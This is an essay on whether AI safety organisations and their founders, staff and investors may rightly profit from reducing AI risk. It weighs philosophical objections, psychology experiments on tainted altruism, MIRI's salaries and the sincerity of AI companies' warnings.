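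Frontier AI companies also need billions of dollars for computing, which makes it hard to refuse investors. Apollo can run a useful business with a small fraction of that money. If its investors pressed it to build training environments, it could refuse and shrink more easily than Anthropic could. This difference would narrow if automated safety research became as expensive as Hobbhahn expects.

Two famous companies are also a poor sample, especially when the founders of one came from the other. Critics chose them because they are prominent, and few people would hear about a small security firm that stuck to its purpose for ten years. Avoiding investors doesn't guarantee that an organization will escape the same pull. OpenAI was still a nonprofit when it began to seek large sums of money, and Mechanize's founders had worked at Epoch, which was also a nonprofit.

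The two companies show that founders' sincere intentions and unusual legal forms may not last when much more money becomes available. For a firm like Apollo or Goodfire, that money is most likely to come from AI companies that want help with capabilities work. Each firm could make drift away from safety work easier to detect by publishing how much of its staff time and revenue goes to safety tests, capability tests, training environments and ordinary business software. If the share for safety fell for several years while total revenue grew, the firm's mission directors and donors would have reason to act before the change became permanent.

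## Whether it is wrong to profit from reducing AI risk

Even when a safety company sticks to its purpose, some people think its founders and staff should not grow rich from it. They have at least four different objections:

1. Profit takes money that could have reduced more risk, and it is wrong to take money from so important a cause.
2. Nobody may charge for what they already have a duty to do, and people who can help prevent a catastrophe have a duty to do so.
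3. Anyone who earns money from a danger has a reason to want it to last or to seem large, and it is wrong to profit from such a position.
4. Anyone who helped create a danger may not profit from protecting people against it.

Each objection looks convincing in some cases and absurd in others. Five useful test cases are a vaccine maker, a paid firefighter, a locksmith who also burgles houses, a company that sells safety tools, and a frontier AI company that says it builds AI to make it safer.

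### Money that could have reduced more risk

The objection that profits from AI safety work could be spent on reducing more risk applies to keeping any wealth, however a person earned it. If a founder sells her AI monitoring company and keeps $40 million, that money could clearly reduce more risk, since it could pay 100 safety researchers $400,000 each for a year. The same is true of $40 million that someone makes from a video game. The philosopher Peter Singer argued in 1972 that people who can prevent something very bad, without giving up anything of comparable importance, ought to do it. If he is right, the founder and the game developer should both give most of their money away.

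Without the prospect of profit, there might also have been no $40 million and no monitoring software.

Profit reduces protection when the buyer has a fixed budget. A health ministry with $100 million can buy 25 million doses of a vaccine at $4 each, but only 5 million at $20. During the Covid pandemic, AstraZeneca promised to sell its vaccine without profit, while Pfizer made billions from its own. Airfinity, a health data company, estimated that AstraZeneca's vaccine saved about 6.3 million lives in its first year of use and Pfizer's about 5.9 million. Evidently a company could do enormous good with or without making a profit, though AstraZeneca could afford its promise partly because it had other drugs to sell.

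A research group that charges a safety donor $3 million for work that costs $2 million is like a vaccine maker that charges high prices, because the donor has $1 million less for other safety projects. The comparison doesn't apply to a firm that sells monitoring software to a bank, since the bank would be very unlikely to have given the money to safety research.

### Charging for a duty

A passer-by who sees a child drowning must not demand $10,000 before pulling her out. Yet almost nobody objects to paying firefighters. They have a duty to rescue people because they accepted the job, and the salary was part of its terms. But they may not ask for more money at the fire. Courts take a similar view. In *Gray v. Martino* (1918), a New Jersey court refused to award a police officer a promised $500 for helping to recover stolen jewels, because that was already his job.

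Charging in advance can also go wrong. In 2010, firefighters in Tennessee let Gene Cranick's house burn down because he had not paid a $75 yearly fee. He offered to pay whatever it cost, but they refused. The policy had a purpose, since few people would pay beforehand if they could pay after a fire started. Still, letting the house burn seems worse than putting out the fire and sending him a large bill.

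Like the police officer, a salaried researcher who discovers that a model can help someone build a biological weapon has to report it, and may not hold out for a bonus. Similarly, a company may charge for its safety software, but if it learns that a flaw is about to let attackers take over thousands of AI agents, it should warn the agents' owners whether or not they are customers.

Most people have no comparable duty to work on AI safety. The passer-by can save the child in a minute and may be the only person there, whereas safety work takes years and many people could do it. In *Markets Without Limits* (2016), the philosophers Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski argue that if you may do something for free, you may do it for money. Since a person may test AI models as a volunteer, she may also charge for it. They accept that the circumstances of a sale can make it wrong, so their principle does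 not excuse every price.

Michael Sandel disagrees in *What Money Can't Buy* (2012). He argues that markets can be unfair to people who have little choice, and that a price can corrupt some goods by changing how people value them. One of his examples is a Swiss village that the government was considering as a site for nuclear waste. In a survey, 51% of residents said they would accept the waste, but only 25% would if they received a yearly payment. Sandel thinks residents had seen accepting the waste as a civic duty, and that the payment looked like a bribe.

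Sandel's worry about corruption is a weak objection to ordinary pay for safety work. People don't think less of a cancer treatment because the surgeon has a salary. The objection is stronger when an AI company offers a town money to accept a risk, or offers an evaluator money for a verdict.

The unfairness argument matters most in an emergency. After a hurricane hit Florida in 2004, shops charged $2,000 for generators that normally cost $250, as Sandel describes in *Justice* (2009). The philosopher Matt Zwolinski has defended such prices. He argues that both sides gain from the sale, that high prices attract more supplies, and that it is odd to condemn the seller more harshly than people who did nothing to help. Jeremy Snyder replied that high prices keep essential goods from the poor.

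If only one company could stop a spreading attack by AI agents, and it charged hospitals $5 million for a tool that cost it $50,000 to provide, Zwolinski's point about supplies would do little to justify the price, because nobody else could build the tool in time. In an ordinary year, though, a high price would give competitors a reason to build something cheaper.

### Gaining from danger

In 2002 Leonard Gregg, a part-time firefighter in Arizona, lit a fire so that he would be paid about $8 an hour to help put it out. The fire merged with another and destroyed more than 400 homes. A firefighter on a yearly salary would have earned nothing extra. The strength of the objection that people profit from danger therefore depends on how much their income rises with the danger, and on whether they can increase the danger or exaggerate it.

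Vendors of AI safety tools can make AI risk look worse than it is. If an alarming report brings in 100 new customers who pay $50,000 a year each, the vendor gains $5 million a year. Vaccine makers also benefit from fear, but public health agencies count cases of a disease, so exaggeration is fairly easy to expose. Exaggeration is harder to expose in AI safety because nobody can count catastrophes that have not happened. The objection that profit rewards exaggeration is therefore more serious for AI safety than for vaccines.

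The fact that someone's income depends on AI risk does not show that earning it is wrong. Dentists benefit from tooth decay, and nonprofit staff and civil servants also depend on the problems they work on. If this were enough to make pay wrong, only volunteers could work on any problem. Exaggerating a danger or prolonging it is wrong, but the dependence itself is better treated as a conflict of interest, with someone else checking the vendor's claims.

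### Profiting from a danger one helped create

Suppose a locksmith burgles ten houses and then sells locks to the frightened neighbours. The locks prevent 30 burglaries by other thieves, a net reduction of 20. He has still done wrong, because his victims did not agree to lose their property to make the street safer. He owes them compensation and should not profit from the fear he caused. In *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), a New York court applied the same principle, that people should not profit from their own wrongdoing, when it refused to let a young man inherit from the grandfather he had poisoned.

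A locksmith can also reveal a danger without committing a crime. At London's Great Exhibition of 1851, the American locksmith Alfred Hobbs publicly picked two British locks that people had thought secure, and later sold his own locks in London. Although some people worried that he was teaching burglars, he opened the locks with their makers' knowledge, and the weaknesses were already there.

Frontier AI companies resemble Hobbs when they study weaknesses that would exist anyway, and the burglar when they create dangers that would otherwise arise later or not at all. Anthropic's founders faced this question before they started the company. According to the journalist Karen Hao, Dario Amodei argued while at OpenAI that it should build larger language models as fast as possible but delay releasing them. He hoped this would give OpenAI time to make them safe before less careful competitors caught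 up. Critics reply that the success of GPT-3 in 2020 led researchers at Google and Meta to press for larger models too. Defenders of OpenAI and Anthropic think that someone else would soon have built a similar model.

Nobody can rerun history to find out whether Anthropic's work reduces the total risk from AI. Even if it does, most of the people who face the risk from its models have not agreed to it. Societies let people impose some risks on others without asking. They allow driving, for example, because the risk from each driver is small, nearly everyone benefits, and insurance pays for many of the injuries. But leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have said that advanced AI could cause human extinction, which no insurance could cover.

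The objection therefore applies strongly to frontier AI companies, although it does not prove that they should not exist. Building a frontier model may be right if it is the only way to prevent a much greater danger. A company in that position should still pay to protect people from its own models, much as a carmaker should not charge extra for working brakes.

The case is less clear when the danger comes from a whole industry. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also co-founded Tools for Humanity, which scans people's irises so they can prove online that they are not AI bots. The service becomes more useful as AI systems get better at imitating people, although OpenAI did not invent bots.

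A safety researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic may have done nothing to create the danger, but her shares rise in value mainly because the company sells powerful models. So the objection applies more to her equity than to her salary.

The table shows where each objection has force.

| Case | Takes money from protection | Charges for a duty | Gains from danger | Helped create the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
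| Vaccine maker | When high prices mean fewer doses | If it exploits an emergency | Somewhat, but others count the cases | No |
| Paid firefighter | No | Only if she demands more at the fire | Only if she earns more when there are more fires | No |
| Locksmith who burgles | No | Yes, because he owes his victims a remedy | Yes | Yes |
| Safety-tool vendor | When it overcharges safety donors | If it sells an urgent warning | Yes, and outsiders find it hard to check | Only if it also does capabilities work |
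| Frontier AI company | When it overcharges buyers with fixed safety budgets | If it charges extra for basic safeguards | Partly, but fear can also cost it sales | Yes, to the extent that it adds to the danger |

### How people react to profit from doing good

Many people object to profit even when none of these conditions is present. Newman and Cain (2014), in *Tainted Altruism*, asked 162 adults to judge a man who volunteers at a woman's workplace only because he wants to date her. Participants who read that she worked at a homeless shelter rated his morality lower than those who read that she worked at a coffee shop (an average of 4.75 versus 5.62 on a nine-point scale), even though he did more good at the shelter.

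In a second experiment, 93 people chose between a fundraiser who charged a flat $10,000 and one who took 5% of what he raised but could bring in more. Participants who imagined running a charity were willing to give up an average of about $173,000 to avoid the fundraiser who earned more, compared with about $59,000 for those who imagined raising the same sums for a company.

Newman and Cain think people compare a helper who benefits with one who would have helped for nothing, but don't consider whether a purely selfish person would have helped. In another experiment, participants rated a businessman slightly lower for winning customers by donating millions to charity (5.70) than for spending the money on advertising (6.34). When the researchers reminded them that he could have made the other choice, the ratings reversed, to 6.53 for donating and 5.49 for advertising.

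A more recent study suggests that people mainly object to someone who takes both the money and the credit. Hafenbrädl (2026), in *Social Rewards Protection Theory*, repeated the volunteering experiment with 798 people and found a similar gap, 4.63 against 5.33. The gap disappeared when the man told the woman from the start that he was there to get a date, and he scored about 5.1 at either workplace. In another experiment, people thought less of a resort owner who cleaned up a beach and advertised the cleanup than of one who did so quietly, although both made the same amount of money.

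People are also suspicious of profit in general. In the first two of the seven studies in *Anti-Profit Beliefs* (Bhattacharjee, Dana and Baron, 2017), Americans tended to think that more profitable real companies and industries did more harm. In the third, participants expected an invented organisation to do more harm when it was labelled "for-profit" than when it was labelled "non-profit". In later studies, this suspicion weakened when people had to think about how a company makes money in the long run, for instance by keeping its customers happy.

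Bhattacharjee, Dana and Baron conclude that people underestimate how often profit rewards companies for being useful. People may be less mistaken about this in AI safety than elsewhere, because a company that sells a weak defence against rare disasters could keep its customers for years, while a restaurant that serves bad food loses them.

None of these experiments can show whether profit is wrong, because they measure how many people disapprove of it, not whether those people have a good reason to. The reactions are also inconsistent. Participants who saw both versions of Newman and Cain's volunteer story judged the man about equally moral in each, and agreed that he did more good at the shelter.

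The reactions do have consequences. Daniel Pallotta's company raised more than $305 million for charities over nine years. The company collapsed soon after the public learned that he earned nearly $400,000 a year, and he reported that donations from one yearly fundraiser fell from $71 million to $11 million. People who warn about AI depend even more on trust, because the public can rarely check what they say. An organisation might therefore limit its leaders' pay even though higher pay would not be wrong.

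In Hafenbrädl's experiments, people's trust in the man who wanted a date followed much the same pattern as their moral judgements. If the same is true of companies, a safety vendor that openly says it wants to make money may lose less trust than one that talks only about saving the world. But the experiments were about dating and holiday resorts, and the differences were usually less than one point out of nine.

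### Whether warning of doom is lucrative

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), published in November 2025 by the founders of Mechanize, the company that aims to automate all work, attacked the case for expecting an AI catastrophe. It mainly criticized Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the research group MIRI, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had just come out. One reader replied that it was hard to trust people whose business depended on speeding up AI. Another answered that the same problem applied to MIRI, since Yudkowsky earned $600,000 a year and would probably lose his job if he announced that the risk was low.

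MIRI paid Yudkowsky $599,970 in 2024, according to its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025). His pay had risen sharply from the $188,233 that Intellispect's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* lists for an earlier year, apparently 2022. Soares received $236,614, according to Civic Intelligence's *Nate Soares*, a page compiled from tax filings.

MIRI's other staff earned far less. MIRI spent about $4.9 million on pay and benefits for 28 employees in 2024. Without Yudkowsky's salary, that averages roughly $160,000 for each of the others, although some may have worked for only part of the year. A later job advertisement, *MIRI Comms is hiring*, offered $80,000 to $160,000 for most communications staff and much more for exceptional candidates, and invited well-known media figures worth $500,000 a year to get in touch. Another advertisement, *Manager (Technical Governance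 Team)*, offered $120,000 to $230,000. The top of that range is well below the lowest salary Anthropic advertised for alignment researchers.

MIRI's warnings were not bringing in much money at the time either. In 2024, donors gave it $595,907, slightly less than it paid Yudkowsky. Its total income was $1.5 million, mostly from investments, and it spent $6.5 million. It covered the difference from savings, which fell from $19.7 million to $15.2 million. MIRI was not running a fundraising campaign then, so these figures do not show how much it could have raised. But an organisation that mainly wanted to make money from fear would probably have run one.

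Other participants in the dispute pointed out that $600,000 is not unusual for a senior person in AI. One noted that Soares had been a software engineer at Google and Microsoft and could easily return to industry. Another replied that most people with scientific training never earn nearly that much, and that the AI industry should not be the standard for an organisation with a charitable mission. A third thought the salary had probably not affected Yudkowsky's views but could still damage his credibility. That concern is reasonable, given how people reacted to Pallotta's $400,000.

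Yudkowsky's history is evidence that money did not create his beliefs. He has warned about AI since the early 2000s, when there was little money in it. Civic Intelligence's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* lists about $2.4 million in MIRI pay across 11 tax returns. Excluding 2023 and 2024, he averaged about $138,000 a year. He has changed MIRI's direction twice. In 2001 he told its main donor, who had been paying for an attempt to build advanced AI quickly, that making such AI safe might be a problem. In the early 2020s he said publicly that technical safety research would probably not succeed in time, and MIRI largely turned to warning the public.

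Yudkowsky has also said that someone once gave him cryptocurrency, separately from his salary, partly so that he would feel free to change his mind. This unusual gift might reduce his conflict of interest, since a person with savings can afford to lose a job, but if he changed his mind he would still have to give up his reputation and disappoint his friends.

Matthew Barnett, one of Mechanize's founders, defended his own views in a similar way. He agreed that the suspicion was more plausible in his case because he could make far more money than Yudkowsky. But he had argued publicly against fears of AI since at least 2023, before he planned to start a company. He thought people's social circles influence them much more than money does.

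This evidence deserves the same weight for both men. It suggests that neither adopted his views for the money, but money can make people slower to abandon views they already hold. If Yudkowsky decided that AI was safe and then earned $300,000 a year less for ten years, he would lose $3 million. A 30% fall in Anthropic's share price would cost Dario Amodei about $1.2 billion, or 400 times as much, excluding the shares he has pledged to charity. An extra million matters less to a billionaire, so this does not make Amodei 400 times as biased. But anyone who distrusts Yudkowsky because of his salary has at least as much reason to distrust people who are getting rich by building AI.

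### Whether companies' warnings are marketing

Some critics think AI companies warn about AI to make their products sound powerful. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest version of its GPT-2 model for nine months because people might misuse it, and some researchers accused the company of seeking publicity. Some critics also accuse companies of exaggerating risks to get rules that small competitors can't afford to follow. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

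Some of the warnings came before the products. In February 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He may have believed this and also found later that such statements attracted investors and staff.

The long list of dangers in Anthropic's stock market filing is little evidence of what its executives believe. Investors can sue a company that hides an important risk, so lawyers have a good reason to mention every danger they can think of.

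A company's warning is better evidence of sincerity when the company also supports measures that would cost it money. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, the California bill that would have required yearly outside audits. Anthropic asked for changes that weakened the bill, then said its benefits probably outweighed its costs, without fully endorsing it. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed the milder law that California passed. OpenAI's record on these bills doesn't fit well with the accusation that it tried to use regulation against small competitors, since SB 1047 applied only to developers of the largest models. But both companies were more willing to describe the danger than to accept strict rules about it.

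Whether a warning is likely to be marketing also depends on its content. "Our model is powerful, so trust a careful company like ours" is good advertising, which is a good reason to doubt it. Suspicion of marketing is a poor reason to doubt a company that says "Our model is unsafe and you should not use it" or reports test results that delay its own product, because neither is good advertising.

### Investing in the companies one warns about

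A person can also profit from AI without working on it. Anthropic invited several people who were worried about AI risk to invest in its first funding round, when the company was worth about $1 billion. One of them refused, and later explained on LessWrong that he did not want to suggest that starting another AI company was a good idea, or that he trusted Anthropic's leaders to be careful enough. He suspected that Anthropic wanted such investors partly because their names would reassure others. As he remembered it, he also would not have had a vote, because someone else would have managed the shares on the investors' behalf.

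The decision was expensive. If Anthropic's value rose from $1 billion to about $1.5 trillion, and later sales of new shares halved his stake, a $100,000 investment would have become $75 million. That could pay more than 180 safety researchers $400,000 each for a year.

One reader told him that his refusal had made no difference, because the sum was tiny and Anthropic would have found the money elsewhere, and that he could have invested and still criticised the company in public. Another reader disagreed, arguing that early investors are harder to replace than later ones, and that much of Anthropic's first staff joined because people who cared about safety seemed to approve of it. This reader added that companies tend to shut critical investors out of later funding rounds, and that an investor who calls for strict regulation would be arguing against his own financial interest.

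The reply about endorsement seems right for well-known people who invest in a first funding round, when a company has little except its reputation. It hardly applies to someone who buys shares on the stock market. She buys them from another investor, so the company receives nothing, and nobody takes her purchase as a sign of approval.

There is also a case for buying shares in a company because it is dangerous. The economist Brigitte Roth Tran argued in 2019 that a charity may do more good by investing in the firms it opposes, since those shares pay most when the problem is worst. Suppose a safety donor has $10 million, an AI boom and a slump are equally likely, and money for safety does twice as much good in a boom. If she keeps cash, her money does as much good on average as $15 million spent in a slump. If she buys AI shares that would be worth $16 million in a boom and $4 million in a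 slump, she still has $10 million on average, but it does as much good as $18 million spent in a slump.

The calculation assumes that she will donate the money and that the shares won't affect her judgement. The second assumption is harder to accept if she advises governments, because a rule that prevents a dangerous boom would also shrink her fund. Someone in that position could invest in something else or give the shares to a charity that makes its own decisions, as Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz did with their Anthropic stake.

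Some people invest hoping to influence the company. Moskovitz reportedly came away from talks with Dario Amodei believing that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it said did push the frontier, and some employees later said the company had never formally committed not to. An investor who wants influence should therefore ask for a vote or a written promise. Without either, she is mainly betting that the company will succeed, and she should say so when she warns people about the company, as Jacob Coxon did when someone asked about his OpenAI shares.
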